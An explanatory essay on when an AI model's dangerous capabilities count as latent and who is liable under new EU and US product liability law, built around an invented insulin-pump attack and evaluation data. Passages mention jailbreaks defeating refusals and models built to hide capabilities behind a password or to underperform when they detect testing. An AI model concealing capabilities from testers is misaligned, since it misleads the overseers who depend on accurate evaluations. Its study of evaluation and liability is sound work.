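# Latent AI capabilities found after release, and who is liable for them

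## The technology and the law a reader needs first

A latent AI capability is something a released model can do only under conditions nobody tried before release. These conditions may be ordinary, such as more computing time, better software around the model, an extra tool or further training. If the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into a medical device, and someone uses it to hurt a person, the victim will look for someone to sue. The company that trained the model will probably reply that it tested for that ability and found nothing. A court then has to decide whether the model was already defective when it was released, whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and whether that company, a company that built on the model or the person who used it should pay. In the European Union, the rules for such cases change on 9 December 2026.

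### Models, weights and scaffolds

Most of the models in question are large language models. A large language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour, and training adjusts them, first on enormous quantities of text and later on graded attempts at tasks. The trained weights are stored in a file. The producer of a hosted model keeps this file on its own computers and gives customers access to the model over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the file, run it and alter it.

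A model only outputs text, so it cannot break into anything without a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that connects it to the world. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, which write and repair software with little supervision, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The core of the scaffold is a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model replies with a command, which the scaffold runs. The scaffold then adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating these steps until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Other parts of the scaffold limit how much of the history is sent (a model can take in only so much text at once), keep notes between sessions, decide which commands need a person's approval, and sometimes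 start more copies of the model to work on parts of the job.

Scaffolds differ greatly in size. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, but the comparison is loose because the models and dates differ. Safety controls also vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent has limits on cost and on the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has rules about permitted commands, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sealed-off environment for running commands. Because these controls are outside the model's weights, a producer that relies on them loses them when someone else writes the scaffold.

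Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than to train it. A convenient measure is the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A larger budget lets an agent try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. A user can also run the same task many times and keep the attempt that works.

The same file of weights can run in many setups: with a simple or elaborate scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop), with or without a given tool, for a minute or a week. Elicitation means finding the setup that gets the most out of a model, and a tester who tries one scaffold at one budget has tested only one setup. Researchers disagree about whether a model already "has" a capability if it fails today but would succeed in a better scaffold. Further training differs from elicitation because it changes the weights, which produces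 a different file.

### Defect, fault and foreseeable risk

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant was careless. European product liability does not require this, so a producer can be liable even if it took every care. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

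A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that Union or national law requires. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (European Law Institute, 2026) notes that the test is objective and depends on what the public at large may expect. The public is not entitled to expect absolute safety, so the fact that a product hurt someone does not by itself prove a defect. The Institute, an independent body of European lawyers, also cautions that while defects in a product like a kettle are exceptional, software errors are more or less constant and largely unavoidable, so courts will have to decide which ones the public must accept.

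The producer holds the test records, so a claimant would find it very hard to prove a case alone. The European Parliament and Council therefore let courts order the producer to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because of technical complexity. The producer may rebut the presumption.

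Of the producer's defences, the development-risk defence matters most for latent capabilities. Under it, a producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow the defect to be discovered. Member states may depart from this rule. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products.

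American product liability is state law and varies by state. The European Law Institute notes that most states follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law that describes a strict liability much like the European one. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 leans further towards negligence and is not generally accepted. Both Restatements describe products as tangible things, but courts no longer rule out that software can be a product, including courts now hearing suits over chatbots.

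American lawyers sort defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, which fits a model poorly because every copy of the weights is the same. Design and warning claims remain, and both depend largely on whether a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning would have reduced a danger that the producer could have foreseen. For a capability that nobody had found, the burden of proof matters a good deal. In much of the United States the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable, whereas in Europe the producer has to prove, as a defence, that the defect could not have been discovered.

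### What the Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's Directive counts software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials. Its preamble gives AI systems as an example, and it makes no difference whether the customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's model. It probably does cover a company's open-weight model, even one given away, because a product supplied free of charge in the course of business still counts as supplied on the market. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian developer's guide for small firms, tentatively takes the same view of free tools on a company's website.

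It is also unclear whether open weights count as software or as information. According to the preamble, neither information nor "the mere source code of software" is a product. A defendant could call a file of weights information because it is a long list of numbers. But the file is also the working part of an AI system, and people download it to run it, so it is probably better classed as software. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling.

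Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes (the defective product itself does not count either);
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The Directive covers property used for both private and professional purposes, but not data used for both. As the European Law Institute observes, it also does not protect private data against copying or disclosure. It does not compensate pure economic loss, such as money a person loses by following flawed investment software.

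These limits exclude most of the usual losses from a cyberattack, including a company's lost sales, a ransom and a stolen customer database. A hospital whose computers fail cannot claim under the Directive, but a patient harmed by the failure can. Victims keep any other rights national law gives them in contract or for negligence, but fault usually matters again in those claims. The right to compensation under the Directive normally ends ten years after the product first reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

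### Software or service

The Directive does not cover services as such, and a hosted model looks a little like both a product and a service. The customer sends text to the producer's computers and gets text back, without ever receiving the weights.

The test that the European Law Institute proposed in June 2026 turns on who is using the software. Its comparison is with cars. If a dealer sells a defective car, the buyer uses the car and the car is a product. If a taxi company carries a passenger in the same car, the company is the user, and what the passenger gets is a service. To apply this to software the Institute suggests four criteria:

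1. who chose this software for the purpose, instead of some other means;
2. who decides when and how often it runs;
3. who feeds it prompts, commands or other data;
4. who primarily oversees and checks the output.

Somebody who asks a chatbot for a good restaurant nearby is using the chatbot, while somebody who consults a restaurant guide that runs a chatbot in the background is using the guide. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a companion chatbot urges a lonely person towards suicide, and the Institute classes that chatbot as a product.

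A hosted general-purpose model counts as a product under the first three criteria, because the customer chooses it, starts it and writes the prompts. The fourth criterion fits agents less well, because an agent may work for hours while nobody reads the output, and most of the text the model receives in that time comes from the scaffold. Still, neither fact makes the producer the user. The classification might change if the producer ran the whole job itself and delivered only the result, which is closer to the taxi example.

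The European Law Institute presents the test as tentative, pending a ruling by the Court of Justice. Its drafters had also helped to write proposals that fed into the Directive, so they know the text well but may not be neutral about its reach. If the Court did call a hosted model a service, the claimant could fall back on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment on a defective fluid that a Danish public health provider made in one of its hospitals for use in another. The Court held that product liability applied although nobody had sold the fluid. By analogy, a provider that develops software for its own service could be liable as the manufacturer of that software. The Institute doubts whether the analogy holds where software and service are closely interwoven, and in a hosted model they are very closely interwoven.

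### Which law applies to which model

The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market or go into service there after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the new directive nor the old. The European Parliament and Council corrected the date in May 2026.

The 1985 directive and the national laws based on it still apply to anything released earlier, including most of the models in use today. What matters is when a model was first supplied in the Union, so one released there in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it first causes harm in 2028, unless someone has since changed it so much that it counts as a new product. Whether software is a product was disputed under the old law, as Januschewsky recalls, so a claimant may lose before the court considers whether the model was defective.

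Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany has since finished too. The government's February bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), set out the first full reform of German product liability since 1989. Parliament passed it on 8 October, and it appeared in the law gazette on 27 October. The law takes effect on 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, though Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error supports a claim. Austria is late; its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament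 on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill.

Victims are worse off if a state is late in turning the Directive into national law. As a rule, nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company until the state has done so. In the meantime, the state's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. If the wording does not allow enough, the victim may have to sue the state.

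### The insulin pump

An invented case shows how these rules apply to the technology. In March 2027 a producer releases a new model commercially in the European Union, in member states that have put the Directive into national law. Before release, the producer tested the model on a dangerous hacking task in 20 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each, a total budget of 50 million, and the model failed every time. In December 2027 an attacker uses the model to disable an insulin pump worn by a person with diabetes. Without insulin, the wearer's blood sugar rises, causing injury.

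The case has three variants, which differ in what happened to the model between March and December.

| Variant | How users get the model | What is new since release | Weights used in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hosted by the producer | A larger token budget, and nothing else | As released |
| B | Open-weight | A third party's scaffold | As released |
| C | Open-weight | Further training on specialist data | Altered |

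In variant A, the model has never left the producer's computers, so the producer could have capped the budget or cut the attacker off. In variant B, the producer can do neither, and a second company, the tool builder, built a scaffold that the tests never included. In variant C, someone has also changed the weights, so the model used in the attack is no longer the one the producer tested.

The Directive protects any natural person whom a defective product harms, so it does not matter that the wearer never used the model and has no contract with anyone who did. The European Law Institute gives the example of a bystander hit by a self-driving car. The Directive clearly covers the injury, and it also covers the pump if the wearer owns it and the attack ruined it. The wearer will find it harder to prove defect and causation, and much of the evidence on both is in the records of those 20 runs,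 which the producer holds.

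## What it means for a released model to have a latent capability

The model in the insulin pump case failed 20 times before its release in March, but in December an attacker got it to succeed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes numerous cases in which people elicited latent capabilities from real models, sometimes long after release. Whether such a model had the capability all along depends on what counts as a capability and on how much of the later success came from the model.

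A released model has a latent capability for a task if:

1. it succeeds at the task, at a stated rate, under stated conditions (the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts);
2. nobody tried those conditions before release, and the model had not shown the capability under any that people did try;
3. the success owes enough to the model, as opposed to whatever the conditions supply.

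The second part depends on how much the producer tested the model, so the same capability in the same weights can be latent after an afternoon of testing but known after a month. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "enough" in the third part.

### Weights, conditions and curves

One account treats a capability as a property of the weights. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "absolute capabilities" for everything an AI system could do given any hypothetical set of tools and opportunities. A chatbot has these even while its weights are in storage and not running. Its "contextual capabilities" are only what it could do right now with the tools it has.

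The weights account fits an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a high probability to the right answer.

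The best evidence for this account comes from further training that changes very few of a model's parameters (individual weights). In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained version. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. A hundred randomly chosen parameters can hardly store a new skill, so most of what the training brought out must already have been in the rest of the model.

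But "any hypothetical set of tools" has no limit. Almost any model is capable of disabling an insulin pump if it is given a program that does so at the press of a key. The account is also hard to apply, because testers mostly see behaviour. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one to someone who compares only what models do.

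The conditional account builds on a view of human ability that philosophers have debated since the early twentieth century, which holds that a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. On this account, a model has a capability if there are suitable conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is a real attempt at the task. This does not require assuming that the model has intentions, because an attempt can be identified by how the output varies with the request. Suppose a model is asked for commands to send to a pump. If the request gives a different network address, the commands should change to match, and if the request is only reworded, their substance should stay the same. A model that recites a memorised script fails this check even if the script happens to work.

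This account explains that a refusal is poor evidence of inability because the model made no attempt. Its weakness is that "suitable conditions" could again include the program that does everything. It also treats capability as yes or no, although testers usually measure a success rate.

The third account puts numbers on the conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, proposed it in 2026. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a capability is a curve that shows how success rises with the computing spent on each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind it, define the curve for tasks that a model either solves or does not:

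S(t) = (number of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens) ÷ (number of all runs)

If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound, and a latent capability may lie beyond that point. In the insulin pump case, the producer capped each of its 20 test runs at 2.5 million tokens, so the runs trace the curve only that far, regardless of their combined total. If the task takes ten million tokens of continuous work, none of those runs could have finished it. AISI finds that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also need more computing, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

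Long runs do not always make the best use of tokens, however. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. Once continuing a run would gain less than independent attempts would, starting afresh is better. Testers therefore have to report how they divided the tokens between attempts as well as how many they used.

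A scaling curve also applies only to the test procedure that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Features of the procedure, such as a limit on the number of steps, can also cause weak scaling, so a flat curve in one scaffold does not rule out a rising one in another.

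For a dispute about a particular model, the conditional account with the curve's numbers filled in works best because it yields a claim that an expert can check, such as "in this scaffold, with 50 million tokens, the model succeeds in three runs out of ten". The weights account explains why it can make sense to say that a file released in March already had the capability it showed in December, but it doesn't by itself give a court anything to measure.

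### Paper, a supplied answer and a million tries

A capability that appears only when a model can use notes it wrote itself is still the model's. Most people would say that someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers only with pencil and paper can multiply, because the paper just stores the intermediate results she works out. Much of a scaffold stores a model's work in the same way. For example, when a run grew too long for the models to take in at once, McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with a summary that the model itself had written.

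Sharkey and colleagues describe a system such as GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator on the web. They call addition a "reachable capability" in this case. The calculator does the sum, but the model has to find it, enter the right numbers and use the result. Those skills may be all an attacker needs. Similarly, an agent might download a pump's technical manual halfway through an attack. The manual supplies the facts, but the model has to turn them into working commands.

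At the extreme, the scaffold supplies the answer. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that has no hacking capability of its own, but whose standing instructions include the documentation for attack software, so the combined system may be dangerous. The more complete the documentation is, the less of the resulting capability belongs to the model. A model needs skill to turn a general manual into an attack on an unfamiliar device, but almost none to copy out a finished command. The weights account, taken literally, counts both as capabilities of the model. The check for a real attempt separates them, because a model that only copies will send the old command even when the device is changed.

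A weak model that succeeds once in a million tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million independent tries, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. If the task is to guess a six-digit access code, this shows nothing about the model, because a program that counts from 000000 to 999999 is certain to succeed. The danger comes from a lock that allows a million guesses. But random text would practically never produce a new and complicated attack program, so a model that writes one once in a million tries is doing far better than chance. Someone who can check the results automatically could find the one that works, though at 2.5 million tokens a try, a million tries would use 2.5 trillion tokens.

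Researchers guard against mistaking luck for capability by setting a minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success as practically impossible below a threshold near zero, and treats the capability as stable above a second, higher threshold. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it. For a dangerous task, the right threshold depends on how much a failed attempt would set the attacker back. An attacker who can practise on a second-hand pump at home can fail thousands of times, but one whose first mistake sets off an alarm needs a model that works nearly every time.

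### Where the extra capability comes from

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI sort these additions by source. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a model's original training or the standard training that follows it.

Inference gain comes from more inference compute. The model produces every step of the successful attempt, so nearly all of the result comes from the model. The exception is a run in which something outside the model grades the attempts, as in the exam above, because the grades also add information. This added information matters less if the attacker could easily get the same signal, for instance by seeing whether a pump stops.

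Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. It is harder here to tell how much of the skill is the model's and how much is the builder's. A debugger shows what a program does, but the model still has to work out what is wrong with it. If a builder writes years of security expertise into the prompts, though, a good part of the skill is the builder's.

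Asset gain comes from things the producer and its testers could not get, such as classified data, specialised hardware or undisclosed software flaws. The asset may contribute more to the result than the model does. For example, if a government agency gives a model an undisclosed way into a pump, the hardest part of the attack is done before the model starts.

Real attacks combine these sources. An agent that searches for software flaws needs tools to look for them and a large budget to try many attacks. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. They accept that many striking results, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, but they answer that regulators should look beyond the model as well. The objection is more useful than their answer for working out who contributed what, because if only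 the strongest models succeed in a given scaffold, the scaffold alone cannot explain the success.

In their taxonomy, Goemans and colleagues put fine-tuning for a narrow purpose (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) under systems gain, together with tools and prompts. This grouping is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know how danger can grow after release. But only fine-tuning changes the weights, so the grouping hides a difference between variants B and C that matters to a court.

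### Learning, refusal, misbehaviour and concealment

A capability that a model learns after release is not latent, because the model did not have it at release. In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. Goemans and colleagues explain that today's large language models mostly do not learn this way, partly because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. Fine-tuning is common, however, and it can either bring out a capability the model already had or teach it a new one.

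Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. Just before each training example, one records the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answer. One then adds up how much worse each prediction was than the finished model's average on fresh examples:

EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss just before the example − average test loss of the finished model)

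Excess description length (EDL) measures how much useful information training put into a model's weights. If the model already has the capability, the loss falls after a few examples and EDL stays small. For instance, a single example may show the model that "What is 2 + 2?" calls for "4" rather than "a simple addition problem", without teaching it any arithmetic. If the model has to learn the subject, the loss stays high for much longer and EDL grows. *Bits That Count* tested the measure on several model families and found that eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

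The measure has limits as evidence. It depends on the training method, so two experts can get different figures from the same data. Learning the format of an answer can also look like learning the subject unless the expert scores only the answer itself. No agreed figure separates eliciting from teaching, although many cases are clear because the gap is several orders of magnitude.

Sharkey and colleagues treat refusal as a propensity, a tendency to do one thing and not another. Their example is GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content but could be made to do so with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat the refusal. If the producer knew what the model could do and relied on it to refuse, a jailbreak reveals a weak safeguard, not a latent capability. It reveals both if testers mistook a refusal for an inability and never tried to get round it.

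A tendency to misbehave is also a propensity. In the pump case a person directs the attack, so what matters is whether the model can carry it out. If an agent disabled a pump while doing some harmless job, the complaint would be that it did so unasked, even if everyone had long known that it could.

Finally, a model may do worse in a test than in use because something in the input shows that it is being tested. Hofstätter and colleagues deliberately built such models, with capabilities that only a password unlocks. More tokens or a better scaffold may not help a tester find a capability hidden this way, whereas a tester could find an ordinary latent capability by using the same set-up as the attacker.

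### Replacing the model

To find out how much of a success belongs to the model, an expert can replace it. The expert keeps the task, scaffold, tools and token budget the same, puts in a weaker model, and runs both models many times. If the weaker one does about as well, the released model made little difference. If it fails, the released model supplied something the scaffold could not. The expert should also run both models in a bare scaffold with nothing but a command line. Suppose the results, out of 100 runs each, are these:

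| | Bare scaffold | Third party's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0 | 5 |
| Released model | 0 | 60 |

Replacing the released model with a weaker one in the third party's scaffold eliminates 55 of the 60 successes, and removing the scaffold from the released model eliminates all 60. These losses add up to 115 because they overlap. Most of the successes need both the released model and the scaffold, so subtraction cannot split the result into a share for each. Formulas for dividing a joint result exist, but they depend on a choice about how to divide the overlap. The figures do show that the scaffold did not simply supply the answer, because the weaker model had the same scaffold and nearly always failed.

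The choice of substitute can distort the test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) ran three leading models in four scaffolds and scored how well the answers helped a user check them. One scaffold raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. A substitute may therefore fail because the scaffold does not suit it, which makes the original model look more important than it was. The expert should adapt the scaffold's format to each substitute without adding any help on the task.

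A second problem is separating what a model contributes from what the system around it contributes, as a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations in April 2026. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, whose company AISLE sells AI security systems, tested small, cheap open-weight models on software flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. They recovered much of the same analysis, and Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort had told the small models which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than finding one in a whole operating system. Fort replied that AISLE had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. That is good evidence for the company's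 system as a whole, but it does not show how much the model contributes.

The same dispute shows why one substitute is not enough. Most of the small models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one found the flaw in OpenBSD. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Qwen3 32B did well on the FreeBSD flaw but judged the faulty OpenBSD code to be sound. In a separate test by the security firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. An expert who used only GPT-5.4 as the substitute would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only Opus. It is safer to use several models, including the producer's previous one and the best open-weight model available at the time of release.

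If every substitute succeeds, even in a perfect test, the attacker did not need this particular model, but the model may still have the capability. The substitutes' success helps show whether the release made a difference to the victim. To find out whether the model has the capability, the expert must also examine what the scaffold supplied, by reading its code and running it with a model too weak to do more than follow instructions.

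### The three variants of the pump case

In variant A only the token budget has grown, so the capability is latent on all three accounts, provided the success was not a fluke. An expert would rerun the attack several times at the December budget and check whether the success came from long, continuous work or from many short guesses. Because the producer hosts the model, the expert can do this only if the producer keeps the old version and gives access to it.

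The answer in Variant B depends on what the third party's scaffold contains. If it offers a command line, a way to keep notes and a loop that retries failed steps, and weaker models fail in it, the capability was latent in the released weights. If it contains a finished attack on this make of pump, and even very weak models succeed, the capability comes from the tool builder's software. In cases between these two, like the results in the table, the model has a latent capability that needs a good scaffold to appear, and the tool builder has also made a real contribution. Because the weights are open, both sides can run the test.

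In variant C, the released file did not carry out the attack, and replacing the model in the scaffold would show only what the altered file can do. The expert has to compare the two files to determine what the training added. If a few dozen general examples are enough to make the released weights succeed, the training elicited a latent capability. If success takes a large collection of specialist data on pumps, the model learned the capability after release. If that data includes undisclosed flaws, much of the gain came from a restricted asset. The person who trained the altered model may have kept no records, or may be the attacker. But the released weights are still available, so an expert can train them again on smaller and more general sets of examples to see how little is enough.

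## How much capability has appeared after release

Giving the same model better software or more computing has produced anything from no improvement to a jump from near zero to a perfect score. The gains are largest for recent models, for tasks where a model can check its own work, and where the first test limited what the model could do. Most of the measurements concern hacking and programming, so they are directly relevant to an attack like the one on the insulin pump but less informative about other harms, such as bad medical advice.

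### Early estimates

An early attempt to compare such gains was a survey. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and methods of choosing among several answers. The original papers used different tests and units, so the survey converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

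CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the computing used to train the model. C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the tools gave Toolformer a CEG of more than 20.

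Most of the improvements in the survey had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. 0.01% of that is $5,000, which a small company or a determined individual could pay.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single one of these estimates. A gain on one test may not appear on another. For example, training a model to follow instructions had a CEG of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. Several of the improvements also involved fine-tuning, so some of the gain may have been new learning, which does not count as latent capability.

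In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the gains by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website or answering hard questions with the help of the web. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's later training, solved 30% (±6 points) in the same scaffold.

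METR then tried to improve on that result without changing the model OpenAI had supplied. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files and browsing. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

The eight-point gain is a better measure of what an outsider could add to a finished model than the more famous jump from 5% to 30%, which started from a model not yet fit for use as an agent. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise capability dramatically once a producer has trained a model competently for this kind of work, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Its researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones.

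### What a scaffold adds and what it can take away

Three months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, got a far larger gain from a scaffold. They repeated a Meta test in which a model has to find an input that exploits a flaw in a small program. In Meta's version, GPT-4 Turbo was given the source code and had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and it scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand put the same model in a scaffold called Naptime, where it could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run its own scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software checked each answer.

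Their scores for four models, including their own rerun of Meta's version, were these:

| Model | Meta's prompt, one try | Naptime, one try | Naptime, best of ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

This is close to the replacement test that an expert would run in the pump case. The two weaker models gained almost nothing on a single try, so Naptime did not simply supply the answer. But a weak substitute can easily mislead, and much of Gemini 1.5 Flash's apparent inability came from a missing instruction. Glazunov and Brand noticed that they had not stated in their prompt that the task was to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, the model's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

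On a second, harder set of programs, the scaffold helped much less. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one try rose from 0.26 to 0.32 with the scaffold, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The benefit was clear over ten tries, where both models scored 0.51 with the scaffold and 0.32 without it.

METR's eight-point gain and Naptime's much larger one are compatible because the two experiments had different baselines. METR's simple scaffold already had a command line and a loop. Meta's test had neither, and it prevented the model from reasoning in writing. A very large gain from a scaffold may therefore be due more to a poor first test than to a good scaffold. In court, this counts against a producer whose own tests resembled Meta's.

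A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. METR found that two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured the effect on open-weight models that other developers had fine-tuned to repair software. One, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solved 49.7% of a standard set of problems in OpenHands, the scaffold its developers had used in training, but 20.4% in the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in a scaffold that could not read the format of its commands. The base models, without this fine-tuning, varied less between scaffolds.

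A tester who tried only the incompatible scaffold would have reported that the model was nearly useless. This matters most for variant C of the pump case, where someone has fine-tuned the weights. The altered model may work well in the scaffold its trainer used and fail in the one the court expert uses.

### Larger token budgets

By 2026 the largest documented gains came from letting models work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments by the Institute and the security company Irregular. Each tested models released through November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which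 almost any attacker could afford.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Fifty million is 25 times two million, and log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64, so the budget has doubled about 4.64 times. The 25 extra points work out at about 5.4 per doubling:

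success ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

| Tokens per attempt | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

The first of these steps takes 2 million extra tokens, while the step from 16 to 32 million takes 16 million for the same gain. An attacker therefore needs more tokens for each further percentage point, but a tester who stops at 2 million measures only a sixth of the success rate reached at 50 million. The formula must eventually fail, because success cannot exceed 100%, and it may not hold beyond the budgets AISI tested.

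The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task can rise more abruptly. Longer tasks need larger token budgets. According to AISI's later study, an agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The average climbs steadily because each increase in the budget brings another group of tasks within reach. In the pump case, the producer's limit of 2.5 million tokens is about where an hour of expert work starts to become possible. Tasks vary widely around this trend, though, so the estimate cannot show whether one particular attack was within reach.

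### Task horizons

Evaluators often summarise results like these as a task horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. They measure length by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, has a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means AISI expects it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the test.

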